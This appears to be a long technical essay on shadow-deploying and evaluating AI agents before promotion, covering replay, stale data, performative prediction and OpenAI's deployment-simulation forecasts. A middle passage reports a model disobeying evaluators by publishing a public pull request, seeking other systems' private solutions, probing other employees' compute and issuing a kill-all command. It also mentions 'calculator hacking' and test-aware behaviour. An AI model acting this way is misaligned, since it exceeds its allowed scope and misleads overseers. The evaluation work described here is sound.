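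Later work reports a wide range of slowdowns. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that answers took 34% longer on average in the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. It recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured one step of text generation for 32 requests at 19.4 ms with ordinary kernels and 88.4 ms with batch-invariant ones, and found that a server's output in tokens per second could fall by up to 74%.

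The remedy, a mode that makes answers reproducible, can itself slow the live process. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 required a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415. A firm that turns this mode on for its agent, perhaps to get a cleaner log, would slow every live request on the same server.

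Both groups propose faster methods, which work because most ordinary kernels give a request the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch has a fixed shape. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then pad the batch with blanks so that its size stays the same while the model writes. This reduced the 88.4 ms to 32.6 ms. Gond and colleagues let the model write at full speed, recheck the text in blocks of fixed size, and go back to the last matching token if the results differ. Only requests that need reproducible answers are checked, so the refund firm could check the clerks' summaries but not the agent's requests.

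Zhao and colleagues state their guarantee as an equation that closely resembles non-interference. For a prompt x and a random seed s,

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′),

where Y is the model's answer, C the set of other requests, p the position in the batch and a the order of arrival. If the agent's requests are part of C, the equation means that they cannot change a clerk's summary, whatever they contain. It does not limit how late the summary arrives, and it holds only for fixed hardware and software. A separate server for the agent solves both problems if the firm can afford one.

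### Training data

Many live processes include models that a firm retrains on recent data. If the candidate adds to that data, it can change a live model's behaviour without affecting its speed. During a shadow stage, the candidate should produce almost no such data, because customers never respond to its outputs. But a badly designed data pipeline might still collect the candidate's logged decisions along with the clerks'. The problem grows once the candidate acts on a small share of cases and customers' responses become training data for both systems.

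Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*. They analysed a 25% test on a large recommendation service, in which whole countries received either the existing algorithm or one that promoted recently published content. Both algorithms learned from the same data. If people in the treated countries watched more new content, the existing algorithm could learn which new content was popular and recommend it in the other countries.

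To check this, Brennan and colleagues measured how much each country's interests had overlapped with those of the treated countries before the test. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, those with more overlap watched more new content during the test. Among the treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. This pattern fits the explanation, but it is a correlation, and countries with similar tastes might have changed in similar ways for other reasons. The researchers don't regard it as fully rigorous evidence.

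They also simulated 100 users and 1,000 items over 100 periods, with ten new items in each. The simulation compared four ways of making recommendations, from random choice to an ideal algorithm that knew what each user would like. When algorithms shared data, the estimated rate at which users accepted recommendations was usually wrong, and in the worst cases nearly ten times too high.

A simplified version of their model shows where the error comes from. Let γ₀ and γ₁ measure how useful the data produced by the old and new algorithms are for making recommendations, and let W be the average strength of the connections through which one user's data affect another's recommendations. If each algorithm's data help both algorithms equally, the test overstates the new algorithm's advantage by about

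W(γ₀ − γ₁).

If the old algorithm produces more useful data than the new one, the new algorithm benefits from that data during the test but loses that benefit when it replaces the old one.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows that such an error can make the worse algorithm look better. Suppose a shop can make each customer one of two offers. 50% of customers accept offer A and 60% accept offer B, but the shop doesn't know this. A "greedy" program tries each offer once and from then on makes whichever has the higher acceptance rate so far. In one case out of five (0.5 × 0.4), the first customer accepts A and the second rejects B. B's rate is then zero and A's always stays above zero, so the program never tries B again and loses, on average, one acceptance for every ten customers.

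If the greedy program shares data with a program that keeps trying both offers, it soon learns that B is better. The other program takes the losses from trying A, while the greedy one just uses the results. The greedy program therefore looks better in a test, although it would do worse alone. Li and colleagues prove that this reversal happens for a broad class of competitors. Over T customers, the greedy program's true disadvantage grows in proportion to T, while its apparent advantage in the test grows only like log T. The ranking stays correct if the worse program is worse because it experiments too much.

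They also propose a check that needs no separate data. The firm gives the apparent winner more of the traffic, and if the overall result gets worse, the ranking was probably wrong. Their proofs concern simple programs that choose among fixed options, so for a large recommendation service or an AI agent, a worse result suggests that the ranking may be wrong but doesn't prove it.

Other remedies require separation. Brennan and colleagues compare three:

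- Each algorithm learns only from its own users' data.
- Users and items are both divided, so that each algorithm also has its own items to recommend.
- Similar users form clusters, and each whole cluster gets the same algorithm.

All three reduced the error in the main simulation. Dividing both users and items reduced it most, and clustering reduced it least. But the first two leave each algorithm with less data, which may harm one more than the other. A candidate that handles 1% of cases and learns only from those would look much worse than it would after promotion. One solution is to compare the candidate's 1% with another 1% that uses the old system and learns only from its own data, and to leave the remaining 98% out of the comparison.

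In the refund firm, data sharing could also favour the agent. If the agent keeps learning from the clerks' daily decisions during the trial, its record will partly reflect their work. After full promotion, the clerks will no longer decide ordinary cases, so the agent will not have those decisions to learn from. Freezing the agent during the trial, as some hospitals require for their models, keeps this benefit out of the record.

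### Reviewers and other staff

Someone has to review the cases where the agent and the clerks disagree. Suppose 20 clerks work eight hours a day, 160 hours in all, and the day's 10,000 refund requests take 144 of those hours. The agent disagrees with the clerks on 500 requests, and each disagreement takes three minutes to review, which adds 25 hours of work a day. If the same clerks do the reviews, they have 169 hours of work a day. They fall behind by nine hours each day, or about 625 refund requests, so customers wait longer even though the agent never touched the order system.

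As with the order server, a team that is busy 90% of the time has less spare capacity than it seems. The extra work also depends on what the agent outputs. A version that disagrees on 1,000 requests a day needs 50 hours of review, so a worse candidate does more harm to the live process even if nobody follows its advice.

The firm could review a random fifth of the disagreements, which would take five hours a day and fit into the clerks' spare time. Reviewers who don't handle refunds would be better still. The firm could also use a language model for the reviews, although one built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. In any case, the firm should cap review hours in advance.

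Staff may also behave differently because they know about the trial, even if they never see the agent's output. A clerk who knows the firm will compare her decisions with the agent's may read each request more carefully. If she fears for her job, she may work faster, or refuse doubtful requests to avoid mistakes that would count against her. Social scientists often call this a Hawthorne effect. Its direction is hard to predict, and it changes both customers' refunds and the standard for judging the agent. If clerks approve 9.5% of requests instead of 10%, customers receive 50 fewer refunds a day.

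Switching the agent on and off by the hour won't reveal this effect, because the clerks know about the trial in both kinds of hour. The "off" condition would have to be a workplace without any trial. A fairer test is to announce the trial to a randomly chosen half of the teams two weeks before the others, and compare the two halves during those weeks. The agent starts only when everyone has been told, so it never runs on anyone who is unaware of it. This test is weak if there are only a handful of teams or if the teams talk to each other.

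If clerks know when the agent runs, they can also adjust their work to match. The firm should tell them that it switches the agent on and off, but not when. The firm might wait a few weeks before collecting evidence, since people may pay less attention to a trial once it becomes routine.

### Systems outside the organisation

The refund firm can buy a second server, but it can't copy the public internet. If its agent changes something there, the change may reach people who don't know about the trial, including people testing their own systems.

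OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a case. The company was testing a model designed to work alone for long periods on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training. The evaluators had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the contest's instructions told participants to submit results as a *pull request*, a public proposal to change the code. The model followed the contest's instructions, which put its result on the internet.

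OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but several participants had already read it and used the idea. Six successive record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One came from Opus 4.7, a model made by the rival company Anthropic. Opus 4.7 found the pull request and built on the discovery while another organisation, Prime Intellect, was evaluating the model on the same contest.

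One company's internal test thus became part of another model's test. Opus 4.7's result shows what it could do with the published idea, but not what it would have achieved without it. The contest's records changed for everyone else too. Nobody can say how much of the improvement from 3,030 to 2,890 steps was due to the first model, because the later participants presumably added their own ideas. People might not have noticed the connection without the citations.

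This was an internal evaluation rather than a shadow stage, and publishing a useful training method did no obvious damage. But it shows that a run's outside effects can outlast it. Closing the pull request could not make people forget the idea, so switching the candidate off would not have restored the earlier conditions.

In another case from the same account, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to an evaluation. In a second, during a replay with new safeguards, it tried and failed to connect to other employees' computing resources. In a third, it issued a command to stop every program it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI judged the last two to be low in severity. In a shadow stage, the third could have been much more serious if live software had been running on the same machine under the same user account.

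An evaluator who wants to use a public contest can give the model a private copy, taken on a fixed date, that has nowhere to publish and contains no instructions that conflict with the evaluator's own. The fixed date also keeps other people's tests from affecting the result, since a copy made before the pull request appeared would not have contained it. For the refund firm's agent, such a copy could replace product pages and delivery companies' public notices, but not a live fraud score or a delivery status that changes by the hour. For live data, the firm could ask the outside service for a test account whose lookups don't affect customers' records, or give the agent the answer that the clerks' software has already received.

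## When the candidate reads or leaves state from another time

In a shadow stage, the agent often works minutes or hours after the clerk, and the firm's records keep changing in the meantime. If the agent reads them late, the evidence about it can be wrong even though nothing it does reaches a customer. Giving the agent the answer that the clerks' software received also avoids this problem, because that answer dates from the moment the clerk used it.

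### Data from the wrong moment

Suppose the refund agent agrees with the clerks on 95% of requests when it sees only what they saw. To reduce load on the order server, the firm runs the agent when there is spare capacity, and in 40% of cases the clerk has already decided by then. The order in those cases shows "refunded" or "refused", and the agent repeats that decision. Measured agreement rises to 97% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 100%). After promotion, no clerk decides before the agent, so its agreement with what clerks would decide returns to 95%.

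Hiding the status field helps only partly, because a decision leaves other traces, such as a higher refund count for the customer or a thank-you message. These traces make one answer seem more likely to the agent than it did to the clerk, even if the agent isn't looking for clues.

Stale data usually make the agent look worse than it is. If the agent reads last night's copy of the database, a lamp that was delivered this morning still appears as "in transit", so the agent refuses to refund it.

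A *point-in-time record* avoids both errors. The database never overwrites a value but adds a new entry with the time of recording, so software can later reconstruct what the database held at any moment. For a decision at time t, the agent gets the latest entry for each field that the database recorded before t. For order 17, the entries might be:

| Recorded | Entry | Day it refers to |
|---|---|---|
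| Monday 18:20 | Parcel delivered | Monday |
| Tuesday 10:15 | Customer reports a broken lamp | Tuesday |
| Tuesday 10:40 | Clerk approves the refund | Tuesday |
| Tuesday 10:41 | Payment service sends $40 | Tuesday |
| Tuesday 14:00 | Courier reports dropping the parcel | Monday |

The clerk decided at 10:40, so the agent should see only the first two entries. The database needs the time of recording as well as the date of the event. The courier's report concerns Monday, so a search for everything that happened before Tuesday would include it, although nobody at the firm could have read it before 14:00.

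The right t depends on what the firm wants to know. For a fair comparison with the clerk, t should be 10:40. But if the promoted agent will answer customers at once, it will decide at 10:15, without the next 25 minutes of information, so the firm should test it on what the database held then.

The selection of test cases can also depend on later facts. *DEPLOYR*, the Stanford framework, warns of defining patient groups by exclusion criteria known only after the prediction. At the refund firm, an engineer might leave out requests that customers later withdrew, because those have no final decision. The remaining cases may be easier than average. A live agent can't skip requests that customers will later withdraw, because the withdrawals haven't happened yet.

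A silent trial can expose this fault because the model must handle each case as it arrives. The Stanford team ran 12 models silently for five weeks in early 2023. Whenever a clinician ordered a laboratory test, a model predicted whether the result would be abnormal. The team measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen abnormal case higher than a randomly chosen normal one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). All 12 models scored 0.01 to 0.08 lower live than on past data. For sodium, AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.71. The team suggests that the data may have drifted, that some data in the research database may not have been available live, and that the mapping between the two databases was imperfect. It did not measure how much each contributed.

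Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, did separate the causes for a model at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model gives each inpatient a daily risk of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium. From July 2020 to June 2021 it ran silently on data that reached it within eight hours. The researchers later extracted the same patients' data again from the hospital's research database, which receives entries after a day to a week and processes them more thoroughly. This gave them three results for one model:

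| Period | Source of the data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research database | 0.778 |
| 2020–21 | Research database | 0.783 |
| 2020–21 | Live data | 0.767 |

The total drop from past to live data is 0.011. On data from the research database, the model did 0.005 better in the later year, so changes in patients and care don't explain the drop. The two results for 2020–21 cover the same patients, and the 0.016 difference between them comes from how and when the software collected the data. All these differences are small, and chance could explain the total drop, since its 95% interval runs from −0.033 to 0.056.

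The differences in the inputs are clearer. Of the model's 8,070 input variables, 77% had different values in the two sources at least once, and 20% differed in more than 1% of patient-days. Some values differed because records were updated later. Doctors change a medication's start and end dates as treatment changes, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can arrive up to a day after the result. Other differences arose because the live pipeline failed on 10 days. Of the 46 hospital stays with very different scores from the two sources, 41 included many days without a live run.

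Doctors often cancel medication orders, so the researchers replaced them with more stable records of the medication patients actually received. The researchers also call for databases that record their contents at every moment.

The refund firm can make a similar comparison with little effort by rerunning the agent on last month's requests using today's database, then comparing its decisions with those it logged at the time. The cases that differ help identify fields that changed afterwards. The firm should also run the agent twice on identical data to see how often its decisions differ by chance.

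### Steps judged on the clerk's path

When a case takes many steps, the record can mislead even if the data comes from the right moment. One way to compare the agent with the clerk is to ask the agent for its next step, log that step without carrying it out, and then show the agent the result of what the clerk did. The agent therefore starts each step from a position that a competent person has reached.

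Suppose a customer claims that rain ruined a parcel. The clerk opens the courier's delivery photo, sees the parcel on a wet lawn and approves the refund. The candidate agent would have asked for a receipt instead of opening the photo, so the log records one mismatch. The agent then receives the photo and agrees with the clerk on every later step. If it had handled the claim alone, it might never have seen the photo and might have refused the refund.

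If the case takes 50 steps, one mismatch still leaves 98% agreement. But suppose the agent matches the clerk on 98% of steps in general, and each match is independent of the others. The chance that it matches on all 50 is then

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To match throughout in 90% of such cases, it would have to match on about 99.8% of steps.

The 36% is not a success rate. Many mismatches are harmless because there is often more than one good next step, and an agent may notice and correct its mistakes. But an agent can also match the clerk on 49 steps and send the money to the wrong account on the fiftieth. Mismatches are also unlikely to be independent. If they all occur in a difficult tenth of cases, where the agent departs from the clerk on 20% of steps, overall agreement is still 98%, but the agent matches the clerk on every step in 90% of cases.

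The 36% measures how much of the agent's own behaviour the log covers. Under the independence assumption, the agent would stay on the clerk's path for about 31 of the 50 steps on average. After that, the log records its choices in positions it might not have reached by itself.

This problem is familiar from *imitation learning*, in which a program learns to copy an expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that statistical learning commonly assumes independent observations, but in imitation learning later observations depend on the program's earlier actions. They propose a method for training the program to perform well in the situations its own actions lead to.

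#### Evidence from driving

Researchers can test the same self-driving program with or without feedback. In an *open-loop* test, the program plans a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and researchers typically measure how far this path is from the human driver's. The recorded car follows the human's path whatever the program plans. In a *closed-loop* test, a simulator moves the car according to the program's steering, so an error changes the program's later inputs. Tesla's shadow mode, as the company describes it, is open-loop in this sense, and so is the stepwise comparison at the refund firm.

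The two kinds of test often give conflicting results. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) tested planners on nuPlan, which combines 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator. In closed loop, a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned ones. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also reports that learned planners excelled in open loop but struggled in closed loop, where they met situations missing from their training data. However, the simulated traffic followed rules similar to those of the winning rule-based planner, which may have given it an unfair advantage.

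Part of the disagreement comes from what open-loop tests measure. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven planners and found no significant correlation between distance from the human's path and closed-loop score. The planner that stayed closest to the human's path had the second-worst closed-loop score. A newer open-loop score, which includes collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, predicted closed-loop results much better. Its ranking of eight planners had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop ranking. The main exception was a very cautious planner that came third in open loop but fifth in closed loop, where slow driving lowers the score.

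Wang and colleagues suggest small deviations that build up over a drive as one possible explanation for the rest of the gap. *LaWanle* (2026) states more definitely that when a program copies human drivers, its errors compound once it leaves the situations those drivers were in. Two surveys give related reasons. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop tests score a planner in the expert's situations instead of its own, and often penalise valid alternatives. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that such tests can't measure whether a planner recovers from its errors, because its actions never change what happens next.

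Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, studied whether an updated planner should replace the one in use, a decision much like promotion. They trained a planner called PlanTF further on new recordings, in 12 different runs, and compared each result with the original. Six of the 12 updates had lower open-loop error than the original, but all 12 scored worse in closed-loop simulation. Two release rules based on open-loop error would have approved seven of the updates between them. For three of those seven, the closed-loop loss was too large to be explained by the choice of test scenarios. The researchers had trained the original planner themselves rather than taking it from a car on the road.

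Open-loop error was still useful in these experiments. It ranked the PlanTF updates in roughly the same order as the closed-loop tests, and it flagged all four runs in which a second planner failed badly. The researchers therefore recommend using open-loop tests to detect collapse and closed-loop tests to decide whether to release an update.

For the refund firm, low stepwise agreement is a good reason to examine the agent before going further, but high agreement is only weak evidence for promoting it. The firm can improve the record by noting where the agent first departs from what the clerk did, reporting agreement before and after that point separately, and asking a reviewer whether the departure was reasonable. To find out how the agent's own choices turn out, the firm has to let it finish whole cases, for instance with simulated customers.

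### State that survives promotion

A shadow stage can leave every customer unaffected and still cause harm later, through what the agent wrote down at the time. Suppose the firm promotes the agent after 20 days:

1. On day 3, a customer asks for $40 because a lamp arrived broken. The agent calls the payment tool. The gateway blocks the payment but answers "accepted", so that the agent can carry on with the case.
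2. The agent saves a note in its long-term memory: "Order 17 refunded, $40."
3. The clerk who is handling the request sends the customer a new lamp instead.
4. On day 20, the firm gives the agent access to the payment service and leaves its memory in place.
5. On day 30, the new lamp fails and the customer asks for the money back. The agent finds its note and refuses, because the firm has apparently paid already.

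The customer never received any money. The agent's reasoning is sound, but the note it relies on describes a payment that happened only in the shadow stage.

The queue of proposed payments could do more damage. If the job that makes payments treats the queued entries as unfinished work, it will start paying them as soon as it has permission. The agent approves 1,500 requests a day, so 20 days produce 30,000 proposed payments. The staff have already paid 20,000 of those and refused the other 10,000. At an average of $40 each, paying the whole queue would cost the firm $1.2 million on cases it had already settled. A cache can cause similar trouble, for example if the agent saved the returns policy in the first week and the firm has since changed it.

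The on/off and random-output tests would miss all this because they compare outcomes during the stage, when nothing has changed yet.

The remedy is to carry nothing across promotion by default. The firm gives the shadow stage its own queue, cache and memory, gives the live software no key to read them, and marks every entry with the stage and version that wrote it. At promotion, the agent starts with an empty queue and cache. In case an entry gets through anyway, the payment service should refuse to pay twice for the same order unless a clerk confirms the second payment.

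Memory is harder to handle, because an agent without its notes isn't quite the agent that the firm tested. It may have learned during the stage that one courier marks parcels as delivered a day early, and deleting that note could make the agent perform worse. The firm could have a person check such general notes, rebuild the facts about individual orders from live records, and then run a few more days of shadow stage from exactly that starting memory. Or it could clear the memory every night throughout the stage, so that the record describes an agent that starts each day with an empty memory.

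Before promotion, the firm can rehearse the change on a copy of the system that receives no new requests, so the correct number of payments is zero. The firm also needs a plan for returning a live agent to shadow status. If the agent has promised a customer an answer by Friday, for example, a clerk has to keep that promise.

### Replay and OpenAI's deployment simulation

Replay can't change how a recorded case turned out, but all its inputs come from another time. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reported how well replay had predicted the behaviour of OpenAI's own models. Their method has four main steps:

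1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything that came before each message and delete everything after it.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another model check the replies for unwanted behaviour. The rate of each kind is the forecast.
4. After the release, apply the same checks to the new model's live conversations.

Each replay covers only one reply, so the new model never continues from its own earlier answers. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

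The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026, after removing information that could identify users. They excluded conversations from business customers and those with attached files, among others. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, such as hateful content and false claims to have finished a task. The main test was a forecast for GPT-5.4. The team registered predictions before the release, then improved the replay software and registered new ones afterwards. Nobody on the team had yet looked at the live results, so the final forecasts were still blind.

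#### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The baseline, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7. These cases come from three releases and cover only forbidden content, because the baseline has no prompts for the other behaviours.

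The comparison is slightly less one-sided than it looks, because three of the baseline's six misses concern extremist content, where its prompts produced no violations from any model and so gave no direction. Without those three cases, the result is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, the previous model. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and the statistical test showed no advantage (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Replay therefore helps most when a new model behaves differently, which is when a warning is most valuable, but nobody knows in advance which categories will change.

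The largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. Replay forecast a fall to 1.7, but the live rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only about 3. Replay was better at detecting the behaviour, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before that model's release.

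#### Why the replay environment mattered most

To trace the errors, Williams and colleagues used a comparison much like the one at the Michigan hospital. They measured GPT-5.4 under three conditions:

| Condition | Conversations | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | GPT-5.2's | Replay |
| Replay of its own conversations | GPT-5.4's | Replay |
| Live use | GPT-5.4's | Live |

If the forecast differs from the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations, the older conversations must be the cause, because everything else is the same. If that replay differs from live use, the cause must be the environment, which is everything around the model, such as the software that generates its replies and the tools it can call. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the replay environment had matched the live one perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

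One reason may be that a fault in the environment can skew every replayed conversation in the same direction, so collecting more conversations doesn't average it out. Calculator hacking could be especially sensitive to such a fault, since it consists of using a particular tool in a particular way. The researchers suspect that the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the replayed replies and the software used live, which they have since corrected.

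#### Tools, tests and public data

An agent's tools make the environment much harder to reproduce. Replay can return a recorded result only if the agent repeats a call from the recorded case. Letting an unreleased model make other calls on live systems could cause the harm that the replay is meant to predict.

OpenAI's researchers therefore had another model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's programming agent. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. A judge, also a language model, then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids and in 49.5%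 when it had all of them, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

This result shows that the responses looked real to one judge, not that they were correct. Read-only access to live services can also reintroduce time-shifted state, because a lookup may return current data instead of the data from the time of the recorded session.

Replayed conversations, like live ones, didn't look like tests. When the researchers asked a model to classify conversations as real use or evaluation, it labelled 5.12% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of live ones as evaluation. It gave that label to at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

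Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They replayed about 100,000 of these chats with five OpenAI models and checked 19 categories. The forecast rates were off by a factor of about 3 on average and had a correlation of 0.65 with the live rates. For a slightly different set of models, Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

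Public chats were much less useful for predicting how agents behave. In the six categories closest to agent work, such as lying about tools, Sheahan and Carroll found prediction errors about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the chats they used had no more than two user messages, so this data provides little evidence about long tasks.

Rare failures are hard to find even with good data. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million. A new model may also fail in ways that old conversations never triggered, for instance when it has a tool that earlier models didn't have.

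The refund firm should test its replay environment before it relies on a forecast. It can rerun the same version of the agent on one day's 10,000 requests from the shadow stage, using the exact inputs saved at the time, and compare the new decisions with the logged ones. If the agent approved 15% of the requests then and approves 12% now, neither the requests nor later changes to the database can explain the difference. The firm has to find out what else differs between the replay and the shadow stage before it uses the replay to judge a new version.

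## When the system produces the evidence it is judged by

A firm can save every input at the right moment and still promote a bad agent, because the agent may have helped to create the evidence. *Self-generated evidence* is evidence for promotion that the candidate wrote, influenced or judged. It can arise in five ways, two of them as early as replay:

| What goes wrong | Example in the refund firm | Earliest stage |
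|---|---|---|
| Outputs change the outcomes that the firm scores them against | The agent warns that a customer will complain, a clerk phones the customer, and no complaint arrives | Advice to a human |
| Outcomes are missing for cases that the system turned down | The agent refuses a refund, so the lamp never comes back for inspection | Action on a small share of cases |
| People move towards the suggestion | A clerk approves a request because the screen shows "approve" | Advice to a human |
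| The candidate, or a related model, writes or grades the record | The agent logs "refund completed" after a failed payment | Replay |
| The candidate behaves differently when it recognises a test | The agent reads the returns policy carefully only when it detects a test | Replay |

### Predictions that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would cause activity that changed the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls a prediction *performative* if it causally influences what it predicts. For example, a video gets more clicks because a website recommends it, and a road forecast to be empty can fill up because drivers respond to the forecast.

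Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution D. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the model in use, so it becomes D(θ), where θ stands for the model. Let φ be the system in use today, θ the candidate, and Risk a model's average error. After promotion, the candidate's error is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

A shadow stage measures Risk(θ, D(φ)), the candidate's error on today's cases. Using the candidate can change the cases, and therefore its error. A model in use can thus reduce its error by predicting better or by pushing the world towards cases that are easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call *steering*. For example, an agent that predicts which customers will withdraw their requests could steer by giving those customers such unhelpful answers that they withdraw.

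Economists in the 1950s distinguished *private* predictions, which cannot affect events, from *public* ones. A shadow stage keeps the candidate's predictions private. A public prediction can come true even if it has a large effect on the outcome. Suppose 90% of drivers would cross a bridge if they saw no forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast deters 0.8% of all drivers. If the forecast is 90%, only 18% cross. If it is 50%, exactly 50% cross, which is 40 percentage points fewer than with no forecast.

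In medicine, a good model can look bad because doctors act on its warnings and prevent what it predicted. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients as likely to go into septic shock, and 400 of them would do so under ordinary care. In a silent trial, its precision is 0.40. After promotion, doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of the cases. Measured precision falls to 0.20, although the model hasn't changed. If treatment prevented 90% of the cases, precision would be 0.04. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that this may lead clinicians to distrust and stop using a model that helps patients.

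Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with the data of a published hospital model. They let some flagged but untreated patients receive treatment, and let the treatment prevent some of the bad outcomes. The more often both happened, the worse the unchanged model scored. They also propose a correction:

precision under ordinary care = P(D | A) − CE / P(A),

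where D is the bad outcome, A is a flag, and CE is the change in the overall rate of bad outcomes that the model causes. If the 1,000 flagged patients are among 10,000 in the hospital, P(A) is 0.1 and CE is −200/10,000, or −0.02. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, the original precision.

The correction worked well in simulations. With real patients, though, the hospital has to estimate CE from the effect of the treatment, and this estimate is wrong if an unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and how they fare. Nobody can test for such a factor using the data alone.

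A shadow stage doesn't protect the next version from this problem. If the first version is in use and a second version silently flags the same 1,000 patients, the second version's measured precision will also be 0.20. A weaker model that flags 1,000 other patients, 250 of whom have the event, would score 0.25 and look better.

### Forecasts that bring about what they predict

A model can also look accurate because its use harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. It reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longer on average. But fast-growing tumours respond better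 to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Slow tumours: survivors | Fast tumours: survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| After: only patients with slow tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, and the model's AUROC rises because the two groups now differ more. An evaluator who saw only the AUROC would consider the deployment a success.

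van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such cases exist even in a very simple setting, with one yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. If doctors treated everyone before and now treat only patients with a good outlook, a higher AUROC means that the model did harm. If they treated no one before, a higher AUROC means that it helped. The score alone can't distinguish the two.

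*Calibration*, another common measure, has a similar weakness. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk have the event. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated before and after doctors start using it only if its use changes no treatments or changes only treatments that make no difference. Stable calibration here therefore means that the model was useless for deciding on treatment, even though it looks reassuring.

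Retraining can make the harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that decides who may receive ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such cases, the hospital retrains the model on its own records, and the predicted chance for transplant patients falls to zero. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the records contain no evidence of this because no transplant patient has received it.

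Sometimes a patient who was predicted to die would have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such a prediction *operative*, because it changes only how the outcome came about. The prediction does no harm in that case, but doctors still can't learn whether it was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This makes the evidence cleaner, but it leaves fewer cases to learn from and requires somebody to know which outcomes those are.

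### Outcomes that nobody sees

The warehouse checks whether a lamp is broken only when the refund firm approves the refund, because otherwise the customer keeps the lamp. Such outcomes are called *selective labels* because an earlier decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the term in machine learning to a 2017 paper and notes that medical researchers described a closely related problem, verification bias, in 1983. The main example in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can see what the defendant would have done if released.

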